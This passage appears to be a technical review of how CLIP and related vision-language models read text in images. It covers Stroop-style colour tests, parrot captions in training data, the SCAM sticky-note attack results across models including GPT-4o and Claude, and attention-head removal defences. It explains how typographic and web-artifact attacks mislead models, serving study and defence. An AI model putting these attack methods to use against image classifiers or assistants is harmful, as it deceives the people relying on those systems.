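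Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, ran a much larger version. They generated images of eleven colour names, with 500 variations in font, size and position for each combination of colours. No word appeared in the colour it named. They had CLIP choose a colour for the prompt "The word is written in {colour} font".

| CLIP's answer | White background | Coloured background |
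|---|---|---|
| Colour that the word names | 81.1% | 59.5% |
| Colour of the font | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| Colour of the background | – | 38.0% |
| Another colour | 2.2% | 0.1% |

Rewording the prompt did little to help. On coloured backgrounds, a prompt about the background's colour produced almost the same distribution of answers as the prompt about the font. This was not because CLIP ignores such wording in general. In a separate test with a coloured shape on a coloured background, CLIP named the shape's colour 83% of the time when the prompt mentioned the object, and the background's colour 81% of the time when the prompt mentioned the background. (These figures leave out black, white and grey, which CLIP tended to ignore when another colour was present.)

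To look for the cause, Arias and colleagues examined which of these images activated each unit most. They added up a unit's activations for the top images that contained a given colour label and divided by the total for all its top images. For example, if a unit's three top images have activations of 5, 4 and 1, and the first two contain the word "red", the unit scores (5 + 4) / 10 = 0.9 for that word. They used these scores, together with the units' responses to ordinary photographs, to sort the units:

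- Colour units respond to a colour in the font or the background.
- Colour-word units respond to one colour name, whatever colour the font is.
- Any-word units respond to writing in general.
- Multimodal colour units respond to a colour's name and also to the colour itself in the font and the background.

The remaining units responded only weakly to the Stroop images. Colour-word units became more common in deeper layers, and units selective for text outnumbered multimodal colour units. The multimodal units appeared in earlier layers than those Goh and colleagues studied, perhaps because colour is a simpler property than a person or a place.

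These results complicate the explanation that typographic attacks work through multimodal units. If many units respond to the word "red" but not to red paint, CLIP could answer "red" without using a multimodal unit. Arias and colleagues did not switch off any units, so their classification does not show which ones cause the errors. The classification also relies on the images that activate each unit most, which often show only part of what the unit responds to.

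In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in directions instead. They first tested CLIP and SigLIP-2, a newer contrastive model, on images of ten colour words, each shown in ten ink colours. For the 90 images in which the word and ink did not match, CLIP identified the word in 97.8% and the ink in 20%. SigLIP-2 identified every word, but only 5% to 6% of the ink colours.

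They then replaced the colour names with scrambled words such as "GRIV", keeping the font, size and ink the same, and CLIP named the ink colour about 78% of the time. So CLIP can usually identify the ink colour even when letters are present, and the interference comes mainly from words it can recognise. CLIP also named the ink colour more often as they lowered the contrast and the word became harder to read.

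To compare how CLIP represents words and ink, Teker and colleagues averaged its image embeddings over all images with the same word, and separately over all images with the same ink. For each average, they kept only the coordinates that responded consistently. They then tried to change CLIP's answer by editing an image's embedding E:

E′ = E − (average for the old colour) + (average for the new colour)

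The edit succeeded if E′ was more similar to a prompt for the new colour than to one for the old colour.

| Edit | Success rate | Mean change in favour of the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 100% | +0.093 |
| Ink | 36.7% | −0.002 |
| Both | 100% | +0.117 |

The lengths and directions of the averages help to explain this difference. The word averages had a mean length of 6.36, compared with 2.99 for the ink averages. The ink averages also all pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.79, so exchanging two typical ones moves the embedding by only √(2 × 2.99² × (1 − 0.79)), or about 1.9. Exchanging two word averages, which were longer and less alike, moves it by more than 4.

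This is causal evidence that directions for written words influence CLIP's answers. But these directions use many coordinates of the final embedding, so the experiment doesn't test the role of single units. Teker and colleagues warn that their method may underestimate the influence of ink if CLIP represents it in a more distributed way. They edited embeddings only in CLIP, so it is unknown whether the same explanation applies to SigLIP-2.

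### Why captions teach CLIP to read

Reading the text in an image is often the easiest way to match the image with its caption. Suppose a training batch contains 32,768 image-caption pairs. One image is a photograph of a book cover, its caption gives the title, and 300 captions in the batch mention a book. Recognising the book narrows the choice to those 300 captions, while reading the title may leave only one. Reading can therefore lower the contrastive loss more than recognising the object does.

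Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often this shortcut is available. They ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion captioned web images from the public LAION-2B collection. About 55% contained writing, and about a third of all images shared at least one word with their caption. Across the collection, 15% of caption words appeared exactly in the image, or 30% if near matches count. Lin and colleagues call captions that repeat words from the image "parrot captions".

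Erasing the writing from images and filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels lowered the average similarity between image and caption from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing randomly placed areas matching the text regions of other images lowered it only to 0.326. The difference matters because the makers of LAION-2B used CLIP to discard pairs with a similarity below 0.28.

Because CLIP gives parrot captions high scores, that filtering may also have left LAION-2B with a higher share of them than the web as a whole. Lin and colleagues therefore checked CC12M, a collection built without CLIP. They found writing in 37% of its images, and 6% of its caption words exactly matched that writing. Parrot captions are less common there but still frequent. These figures don't cover the 400 million pairs OpenAI used to train CLIP, but those pairs also came from the internet.

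Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on different parts of LAION-2B to test whether such data cause models to read. Models trained only on images with writing were the best at matching pictures of words with the same words as text, but much worse at recognising objects. With 12 million pairs and a ResNet-50 encoder, ImageNet accuracy was 12.9% when the training images contained writing, 36.0% when they were a random selection and 40.9% when they contained no writing.

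A comparison between models trained on 3 million image-caption pairs, all with writing in the image, is more relevant to multimodal units. A ResNet-50 reached 19.3% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on images that contained none of the words in their captions, but only 1.2% when trained on images that contained all of them. A network can therefore learn to recognise written words while learning almost nothing about the objects they name. To connect the two, it presumably needs examples of both, such as a photograph of a pizza and a sign that reads "pizza", each with a caption that contains the word. The loss then pulls both image embeddings towards captions about pizza.

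Reading text in images can help CLIP, because writing on the web usually agrees with the picture. *Pixels still beat text* describes an experiment with handwritten stickers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Stickers with the wrong category name misled CLIP, but correct ones raised its accuracy from about 87% to 100%.

### How vulnerable newer models are

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive test with real handwriting. Nine people photographed everyday objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 attack words. The researchers also painted over the word in a copy of each photograph, leaving the note in place, so any difference in accuracy between the two versions comes from the writing.

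Each model had to choose between the object's name and the attack word. Across 99 contrastive models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. For a smaller selection of models, the results were:

| Model | Type | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | Contrastive | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | Contrastive | 99.1% | 40.1% |
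| CLIP ViT-L/14 (CommonPool data) | Contrastive | 99.5% | 74.7% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Contrastive | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | Generative | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | Generative | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Generative | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Generative | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing between two options would give 50% accuracy. OpenAI's original CLIP models did worse because they chose the written word more often than the object.

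Among contrastive models, size made no clear difference, but training data did. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models with the same architecture, ViT-B/16, trained on different selections from CommonPool, a large set of web images. Accuracy under attack was 88.7% for the unfiltered data and 71.2% for data selected partly with OpenAI's CLIP. This fits the finding by Lin and colleagues that CLIP favours images with writing, so filtering with CLIP may give later models the same weakness.

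Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, instead report that training data selection had a minimal effect on the success of their attacks. However, they searched for effective additions, including logos and text that does not name the target, whereas the sticky notes carried words chosen in advance. Careful data selection may protect a model from an arbitrary word but not from an attacker who can search for the most effective addition. According to the paper's abstract, some combinations succeeded every time, and attacks transferred to other models with up to 90% effectiveness.

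Generative models, which answer questions about images in words, range from very vulnerable to fairly robust. The sticky-note results suggest that a larger language model helps, although there are exceptions. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The wording of the question also matters for generative models. Teker and colleagues gave the Stroop images to Qwen2-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters. It named the ink colour correctly in 60% of the mismatched images when they simply asked for it, but in 31% when they used a longer instruction to ignore the written word. They suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn attention to it.

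### From the attacks to single units

The best evidence that units matter here is that they helped the researchers find attacks. Goh and colleagues saw that certain units responded to "trash", "meow" and dollar signs as well as to the corresponding objects, and the attacks they built on this worked. None of these texts appears in the name of its target category. Gandelsman and colleagues later used polysemantic neurons in CLIP's transformers to design misleading images in a similar way. But one could guess that "trash" would suggest a waste container without looking inside CLIP, and Goh and colleagues found "shark" by searching category names. It is unclear how much better texts chosen by inspecting units are than texts chosen by guesswork.

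There is also some reason to doubt that a single unit explains the most successful attack in the table. The unit behind it responds to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", but also to necklaces, which have their own ImageNet category. If "trash" affected only this unit, it would probably raise the scores of both categories. The score for waste containers could still rise more if the unit had a larger weight for that category, but a success rate of 95.4% is easier to explain if the word also activates other units that necklaces do not.

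The training objective explains why words and objects would share a direction in the final embedding, but not why they would share a unit. The ReLU in earlier layers may encourage the shared feature to align with a unit, but the typographic attack would work either way.

CLIP also represents writing and objects partly separately. LLaVA's larger version answered correctly for 84.9% of the sticky-note photographs, while the OpenAI CLIP model whose image encoder it uses answered correctly for only 33.9%. The encoder's output therefore seems to contain enough information to tell a clock from the word "taxi", even when CLIP's own score favours the word. Users of CLIP have also found that prompts mentioning both the written label and the object reduce the errors. Some of the separation may come from attention heads that specialise in text. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks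 in CLIP* (2025) uses these heads as the basis of a defence that needs no retraining.

A typographic attack can change a label in the same way whether its effect comes through one unit or many. Suppose the dollar signs raise the score for "piggy bank" by 4. The finance unit could rise by 4 with a weight of 1, or 100 units could each rise by 0.4 with a weight of 0.1, since 100 × 0.4 × 0.1 is also 4. Resetting the finance unit to its original value would remove the whole effect in the first case but only 1% of it in the second, if the finance unit is one of the hundred. Goh and colleagues do not report the result of such a test, and the 36.4% success rate of the dollar signs is compatible with either case.

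## Which parts of CLIP read text

If CLIP reads text with one part of the network and recognises objects with another, a researcher should be able to disable reading and keep object recognition. Whether such a separation supports unit-level concepts depends on whether reading relies on a few units, a few attention heads (each of which handles dozens of numbers at once), or a set of directions that aligns with neither. Most experiments so far concern heads and directions in CLIP's vision transformers, and the earliest covered only the final embedding.

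### A projection that drops spelling

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first measured how closely the image encoder connects written words with the things they name. They represented each category with a picture of its printed name instead of using the text encoder. A ViT-B/32 matched 10.6% of ImageNet photographs to the picture of the right word, compared with 56.7% when the text encoder processed the names and 0.1% by chance. The image encoder therefore tends to place a picture of the word "playground" closer to photographs of playgrounds than chance would predict, but the association is weak.

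Another experiment tested whether CLIP could match a picture of a string to the same string as typed text, out of 20,000 options. CLIP was right for 76% of real words and 62% of random letter strings. The random strings have no meaning, so CLIP must be able to match at least some writing by its spelling alone.

To isolate this ability, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix W that maps the 512 numbers of an embedding to a shorter list, without changing CLIP itself. They applied W to both image and text embeddings and compared the shorter lists by cosine similarity. Each training example had a photograph, its category name, a picture of an unrelated string, the same string as typed text, and a copy of the photograph with the string printed on it. They trained a "forget to spell" version of W to bring the two photographs and the category name together and to push apart items that share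 only the string. They trained a "learn to spell" version to do roughly the reverse.

Both versions also had to keep a penalty small:

R(W) = ‖Id − WWᵀ‖

where Id is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and stand at right angles, so that W picks out a subspace without stretching it. If W keeps all 512 dimensions, it can then only rotate the embedding, which leaves every similarity as it was. Any change has to come from the dimensions that W drops.

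In an invented example, an embedding has three directions at right angles: "looks like a cat", "looks like a goose" and "contains the written word goose". A photograph of a cat with a "goose" label on it is (2, 0, 3). The prompt for "cat" is (1, 0, 0), and the prompt for "goose" is (0, 0.7, 0.7), because a caption with that word may describe the bird or the lettering. The dot products are 2 for "cat" and 2.1 for "goose", so the model picks "goose". Without the third direction, they would be 2 and 0, and the model would pick "cat".

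| Task | CLIP, 512 dimensions | Learn to spell, 64 | Forget to spell, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match photograph to category name | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| The same, with a string printed on the photograph | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Match picture of a real word to the typed word | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Match picture of a nonsense string to the typed string | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |

The separation is nearly complete for spelling, though removing spelling lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by about six points. On 180 real photographs of objects with misleading handwritten labels, the "forget to spell" version raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%, even though the text in W's training data was all printed. Without the penalty, the same version matched only 12.9% of ordinary photographs to their names.

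None of this is evidence that single coordinates represent concepts, because the 64 dimensions that are best for spelling are directions that training had to find, in an embedding whose axes are arbitrary. The result also describes only the end of the computation, so it doesn't show whether CLIP keeps letters and objects separate from the first layer onwards or mixes them until the last step and separates them there.

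### A head for letters

A vision transformer's embedding is fairly easy to trace to individual components because, apart from normalisation, it is a sum with one term for each attention head and each MLP layer. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, measured the importance of some of these terms by replacing them with their averages over many images. When they did this for all the MLP layers, a ViT-L/14 still classified 74.1% of ImageNet images correctly, down from 75.3%. Nearly all of the direct contribution came from the last four attention layers. Earlier layers contribute mainly through their effect on later ones.

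Gandelsman and colleagues then described each late head in words. From a large pool of sentences, their program picks the one whose text embedding gives the direction in which the head's output varies most. It then removes that direction and repeats. For head 8 of layer 22, the first five sentences were "A photo with the letter V" and the same phrase with F, D, T and X. The sentences for other heads were about colours, numbers, animals or places.

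In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) took only the first principal component of each head, the single direction along which its output varies most, and described it from the same pool. For head 8 of layer 22, the list was almost the same as for the whole head, while for some other heads the two lists differed a lot. One direction therefore seems to account for most of this head's role. That direction may well indicate how much lettering an image contains, but it could hardly identify the word.

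### Following a word through the layers

In *Dyslexify*, the revised version of *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for all the attention heads that carry information about writing to the class token. They printed the name of a wrong category on images from ImageNet-100, a hundred-category subset of ImageNet. At every layer of five CLIP models, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the printed word.

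The object probe's accuracy improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy was poor throughout the first half of the network, then improved abruptly and exceeded 99% in the last layer of every model. Accuracy tended to rise after attention layers and fall after MLP layers, so the search focused on attention heads.

The typographic attention score measures how much of a head's attention goes to writing. For one image, it is

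T = (attention from the class token to patches with text) / (attention from the class token to all patches)

and the score of a head adds this up over 10,000 photographs with text along the bottom edge. Suppose the class token gives 0.4 of its attention to itself, 0.45 to patches with text and 0.15 to the rest. The score for that image is 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. The text filled the lowest two rows of patches, so in a model with a 14 × 14 grid a head that attended evenly would score 2/14, or 0.14. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. All of them were in the second half of the network, and the word probe began its steep rise only after them.

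A high score shows where a head looks, which may have nothing to do with how CLIP classifies the image. Hufe and colleagues therefore chose heads by their effect:

1. Rank all heads by their score and start at the top.
2. Remove the head's contribution to the class token, in addition to those already removed, and measure accuracy with and without printed words.
3. Skip the head if accuracy on images with printed words does not improve. Stop after ten skips in a row.
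4. Otherwise keep it out, unless accuracy on images without printed words would fall by a percentage point or more below the original model's. In that case, stop.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy with printed words | Change without printed words | Reading cropped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% → 66.8% | +0.6 | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% → 72.2% | −0.2 | 65.8% → 35.5% |
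| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% → 75.3% | −0.3 | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7% → 68.8% | −0.7 | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% → 78.6% | −0.3 | 74.8% → 54.5% |

The largest gain was 22.06 points, for ViT-G. Hufe and colleagues report removing at most 10.1% of a model's heads, with the maximum in ViT-L (29 of 288). A total of 288 implies 12 heads per layer, but ViT-L has 16 in each of its 24 layers, or 384 in all, so the share is probably nearer 7.6%.

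In the selected heads, they also fixed the class token's attention to itself at a value α and rescaled its attention to the patches to add up to 1 − α. With α = 0.6, for example, a head that gave 0.2 to the class token, 0.6 to text and 0.2 to the rest would give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The higher they set α, the less often the printed word determined the answer. This is good causal evidence that the attacks work through these heads.

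The head with the highest score in ViT-B seems to make a similar adjustment by itself. It gives more attention to the patches and less to the class token when an image contains writing. Hufe and colleagues compared pairs of images with and without printed words, and total attention to patches was higher for the image with words in about 89% of pairs. Many of the unaltered images with high attention to patches contained watermarks or copyright notices.

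The last column of the table suggests that these heads are only part of CLIP's reading ability. It shows how often each model picked the right word for a cropped photograph of writing from a short list. The three larger models kept more than 70% of their original accuracy after the heads were removed. Blurring the text in the image beforehand also protected every model better than removing heads did, by almost 11 points in ViT-G. Some of the writing's influence must therefore reach the class token by other routes. Information about the writing also remains in CLIP's patch vectors, which matters for models such as LLaVA that use them.

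### Finding the heads without labels

The greedy search needs labelled images and starts from each head's attention pattern. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, examined each head's output instead. In the last fifth of the layers, they trained a model similar to a sparse autoencoder, in which each feature belongs to exactly one head. They then scored the features in two ways, averaged the scores for each head, and selected the heads whose averages stood out from the rest of their layer.

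The first, the Clarity Score, is the average pairwise cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate a feature most. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images look alike, while a feature for writing scores low because its images, such as a shampoo bottle, a book cover and a street sign, share little except lettering. The score requires no labels or added text.

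The second is the normalized Text Attribution Score. It uses images with text added in a known place, and asks which patches support a feature. If aⱼ is the head's attention to patch j and gⱼ is how strongly that patch expresses the feature, the attribution of the patch is

aⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average of g weighted by attention. Negative values count as zero. Suppose a text patch has attention 0.5 and g = 4, a cat patch has 0.3 and 3, and a background patch has 0.2 and 0. Then ḡ is 2.9, and the attributions are 0.55, 0.03 and 0. The score divides the average for text patches by the sum of the averages for text patches and for other patches, which gives 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.015), or 0.97.

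To switch off the selected heads, Liu and colleagues set α to 1. They tested five CLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, on four collections of images with misleading text. The averages over the five models were:

| Heads selected by | ImageNet-100, no added text | RTA-100 | Photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues | PAINT | ImageNet-100 with generated signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
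| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H/14 on the photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues. The 95% interval is wide, from 39 to 54, because there are so few photographs. On images without added text, the average loss was at most one point, but ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points with the Clarity Score. Most of that loss disappeared when the researchers suppressed a head only for images on which its output was unusually large.

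Removing heads at random was much less reliable. Over 20 random draws per model, the average effect on images with generated signs ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, and accuracy on images without added text fell by 4 to 12 points. But the best of the 20 draws for ViT-bigG/14 gained 12.6 points, almost as much as the 12.8 gained by selecting heads with the Clarity Score.

It is less clear that the features themselves are needed to find these heads. Ranking heads by text attribution worked about as well with one dictionary per layer as with a separate dictionary for each head, and a simple gradient measure with no dictionary ranked them better. Separate dictionaries helped only with the Clarity Score. An earlier paper by the same group, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), scored random directions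 inside each head instead of trained features and still found heads whose removal protected CLIP well. This makes sense if a head that handles writing does so along most of its directions, since almost any sample of them would then be enough to identify it.

The earlier paper also shows how many heads are involved. On RTA-100, removing 4 heads from ViT-H/14 raised accuracy from 53.4% to 66.5%, removing 15 raised it to 76.3%, and removing 24 gave 75.9%. Four heads therefore account for more than half of the gain, and about a dozen more account for the rest. How well each head locates text also seems to vary from image to image. In ViT-B/16, the features of one head located the word "cauliflower" on a picture of a boar but missed "pot" on a picture of a melon, while those of another head covered all of "pot" but only part of "cauliflower".

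The same method had little effect in the vision encoders of newer models that answer questions about images. For Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, accuracy on the easiest questions with misleading text rose from 49.9% to 52.3%, and removing random heads worked about as well. InternVL3.5's accuracy hardly changed. These encoders pass all their patches to a language model, so information about the text has many more routes than when it must all pass through one class token.

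### From letter shapes to words

Liu and colleagues repeated the text attribution test with scrambled glyphs, which look like writing but cannot be read. The selected heads ranked in a similar order to the one for real words, with a rank correlation of 0.978 in ViT-B/16 and 0.794 in ViT-H/14 (1 would mean the same order). The scrambled version even predicted slightly better how much removing each head would help. These heads are therefore distinguished by their response to the form of writing, not its meaning. Blank and solid borders in the same place also predicted the heads' effects fairly well in ViT-B/16, but not in ViT-H/14, so the ViT-B/16 heads may respond to something less specific than the form of writing.

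The heads differ in this from multimodal units such as unit 244, which responds to "spider" and a few other words, not to anything that looks like print. But the test only shows which heads draw on patches with writing. A head could draw equally on real and scrambled text and still pass on different information about them, and it probably does. Liu and colleagues looked at the features in the last layer of ViT-B/16 that respond to text, using a collection with 100 different words. For 69% of these features, a single word appeared on at least half of the ten images that activated the feature most. The Stroop experiments also showed that scrambled colour names interfere much less with CLIP's answers than real ones. So the head as a whole seems to respond to writing, while directions within it seem to distinguish the words.

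If so, CLIP probably does much of the combining of letters into words before these heads act. A head's output is a weighted sum of what it takes from each patch separately, and a patch of 14 or 16 pixels across rarely contains a whole word, so earlier layers have to combine the letters at the patch positions. The abrupt rise in the word probe's accuracy in *Dyslexify* is consistent with this. The probe used only the class token, so the rise may mark the layer where the heads copy the word to that token rather than the layer where the network first recognises it.

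It is less clear where CLIP links a word to its object. A feature specific to "goose" could represent the five letters or the bird, and neither test compared the written word with photographs of geese. The link must exist by the end of the network, because an attack such as "meow" can make a linear probe output "Siamese cat". The selected heads are close to the end, so the link must form in the patches, in the heads themselves or in the few layers after them.

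### What this means for units

The architecture favors concentrating text reading in particular heads, but not in individual dimensions within them. Each head has its own attention weights, so mixing the outputs of two heads would change what the network computes. Within a head, the dimensions (64 of them in ViT-B) can be rotated without changing the computation, because the matrices on either side can absorb the rotation. Each head is therefore a privileged block of directions with no privileged axes inside it. Removing eight heads from ViT-B changes 512 numbers at once, so the method's success is not evidence that any one of them represents writing.

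The MLP layers are where there is reason to expect meaningful units, and one experiment switched off such units in a different kind of model. In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2-VL-72B, which answers questions about images. They ranked units by how much more strongly they responded to pictures of words than to scrambled words, faces and objects, then set the top-ranked units to zero until the model did badly on a reading test. They had to zero 6.89% of the units in the MLP layers of the model's language part. The model's accuracy at telling real words from invented ones fell by 32%, while its performance on visual puzzles did not fall significantly. Switching off the same number of random units in the same layers lowered both by 21%.

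Units can therefore be the right level at which to remove a reading ability, at least when large sets of them are switched off together. The same procedure failed in the model's vision encoder, where it harmed performance on the puzzles more than reading. But there Honarmand and colleagues switched off coordinates of the attention layers' output. These coordinates belong to the residual stream and have no special status, so the failure is little evidence about the encoder's MLP units or its heads.

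All these models are transformers. OpenAI found its best-known multimodal units in ResNets, whose convolutional layers have to combine letters into words without attention heads, so single units may play a larger part in reading text in those models.

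## Neurons in CLIP's vision transformers

OpenAI found units for people, regions and emotions in CLIP's ResNets. In a ResNet, a unit in the last block is one pooling layer away from the final embedding, so its influence is fairly easy to trace. Neurons in CLIP's transformers are further from the output, and the simplest tests reveal little about what any single neuron does.

The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP layers. ViT-B/32, one of the smaller transformers, has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each. The total of 36,864 neurons is about 14 times the number of channels in the last block of RN50x4. Each neuron has a separate activation at each position (the 49 image patches and the class token), and adds to the 768 numbers of the residual stream at that position.

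The embedding comes from the class token, so a neuron that is active at a patch showing a dog's face can affect the embedding only if later layers move the information to that token.

### Why switching off one neuron reveals little

One simple test is to measure a neuron's direct effect, which is what it adds to the class token itself, converted into the embedding. The direct effect is p₀Pw, where p₀ is the neuron's activation at the class token, w is the list of 768 numbers it adds to the stream per unit of activation, and P is the matrix that produces the embedding. In CLIP, these effects hardly change from image to image, so replacing them with their averages barely lowers accuracy.

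Another test replaces the neuron's activations with their averages, runs the rest of the network as usual, and measures the change in the output. This change, called the indirect effect, includes the neuron's influence through every route to the embedding. But Gandelsman and colleagues point out that redundancy can hide a neuron's role in this test. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the input of a later snow detector, which responds fully to any total above 3. Switching off one neuron lowers the total from 6 to 4, so the detector's response stays the same.

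Later layers can also compensate for the loss by changing their own output. Researchers call this self-repair and had already observed it in language models. A neuron that normally contributes a lot can therefore have a small indirect effect.

### The second-order effect

To get around this, Gandelsman and colleagues calculated how much each neuron contributes to the embedding through the attention heads that come after it. They call this the second-order effect. For an image I, it is

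φ(I) = Σ pᵢ(I) · aᵢₕ(I) · (P Wₕ w)

The sum covers every position i and every head h in all later attention layers. The symbols are:

- pᵢ(I) is the neuron's activation at position i.
- aᵢₕ(I) is the share of attention that the class token gives to position i in head h.
- w is what the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation.
- Wₕ is the matrix that head h applies to whatever it copies to the class token.
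- P is the matrix that turns the class token into the embedding.

The formula follows because the neuron adds pᵢ(I)w to the stream at position i, and each later head multiplies whatever is at that position by Wₕ and by its attention share, then adds the result to the class token. The last factor in the formula, PWₕw, is the same for every image.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 at one patch and 0 elsewhere, two attention heads follow it, and the embedding has two numbers. The first head gives the patch an attention share of 0.5 and has PWₕw = (1, 0). The second gives it a share of 0.1 and has PWₕw = (0, 2). The neuron's second-order effect is then 3 × 0.5 × (1, 0) + 3 × 0.1 × (0, 2) = (1.5, 0.6).

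The formula doesn't account for how a neuron can change where later heads attend or the activations of later neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues left both effects for future work. The formula also omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each attention layer and before P, but their experiments included it.

### Selective neurons with one main direction

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which layers matter by replacing the second-order effects of all neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images. In ViT-B/32, accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers that contribute most directly to the output. In a ViT-L/14 trained on public data, the largest drop was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers.

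They compared the two kinds of effect in layer 9 of ViT-B/32:

| Effect replaced with its average | ImageNet accuracy afterwards | Variance along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

For comparison, Radford and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 63% for the intact model. The lower figure for second-order effects understates how well CLIP would do without layer 9's neurons, because in that test the later layers run as if the neurons were still working normally and so cannot compensate. When the later layers can compensate, CLIP keeps most of its accuracy even though none of layer 9's 3,072 neurons responds to the image. The redundancy must therefore extend to other layers, not just to other neurons in the same layer.

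Each neuron is selective. When Gandelsman and colleagues kept a neuron's second-order effect only for the 100 images where it was largest and replaced it with its average for the rest, accuracy hardly changed. When they instead replaced the effect with its average for those 100 images and kept it for the rest, accuracy fell considerably. They conclude that a neuron's effect is significant for less than 2% of images. But 2% of ImageNet's validation set is 1,000 images, the equivalent of 20 categories, so a neuron this selective can still respond to several unrelated things.

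If each of the layer's 3,072 neurons matters for at most 2% of images, then at most about 61 of them matter for an average image.

A neuron's second-order effect also has nearly the same direction in every image where it is large. Gandelsman and colleagues found this main direction, r, by applying principal component analysis to the neuron's largest effects. They then replaced every effect with

φ(I) ≈ x(I) r + b

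where x(I) is a single number for each image and b is the neuron's average effect. This hardly lowered accuracy, even though one direction accounts for only about half of the variance in layer 9. The remaining variance apparently matters little for recognising ImageNet's categories. The same restriction was more costly in the ResNet RN50x16.

### Describing a neuron in words

Because r lies in the embedding space that images and text share, Gandelsman and colleagues could describe it as a weighted sum of text embeddings. Their program chooses the text that best matches r, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this with the remainder, adjusting all the weights as it goes. If r were (3, 2, 0), with "yacht" at (1, 0, 0) and "limousine" at (0, 1, 0), the program would choose "yacht" first, with a weight of 3, and then "limousine", with a weight of 2.

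They used the 30,000 most common English words as one pool of texts and about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT as another. The strongest texts for three neurons in ViT-B/32 were:

| Neuron | Image descriptions | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| 2914 | Stretch limousine; pinstripe suit; caricature of a celebrity endorsing a brand; neck folds of a Bullmastiff | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |
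| 4 | Falling snow; person in extreme weather; holiday service; bucket on a construction site (negative) | snowy, frost, closings, advent |
| 974 | Hammerhead shark; race (negative); running dog (negative); fishing competition (negative) | runners, races, expiration, dolphin (negative) |

Neuron 2914 is a good example of a mixture. The images in which its effect is largest show both cars and boats. Its concepts include limousines, yachts, pinstripe suits, celebrities and a Bullmastiff's neck folds, and further concepts appear in the top 50 images. The neck folds distinguish it from the topic-like units that Goh and colleagues found in ResNets, since the other four concepts could all belong to a topic such as luxury. The neuron also differs from the conjoined units in ResNets, which respond to subjects with similar names, because limousines and Bullmastiffs don't have similar names.

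Neuron 4 is more coherent, since most of its texts relate to winter. "Closings" also fits if it refers to schools closing because of snow. Gandelsman and colleagues do not report what share of neurons are as mixed as neuron 2914 or as coherent as neuron 4, so there is no figure to compare with the 18% of units that Goh and colleagues judged polysemantic in a ResNet.

The lists should be read with some caution. For neuron 974, a photograph taken during a race has a negative weight, while the word "races" has a positive one. The program chooses texts that add up to the right direction, so a text can receive a negative weight just to correct for another one. The program also needed 128 texts per neuron to get close to the original accuracy, although an embedding has only 512 numbers. With that many texts, it could probably find a description for almost any direction, including a meaningless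 one. The top images are therefore important evidence that the neurons respond to several things.

### Using the mixtures to mislead CLIP

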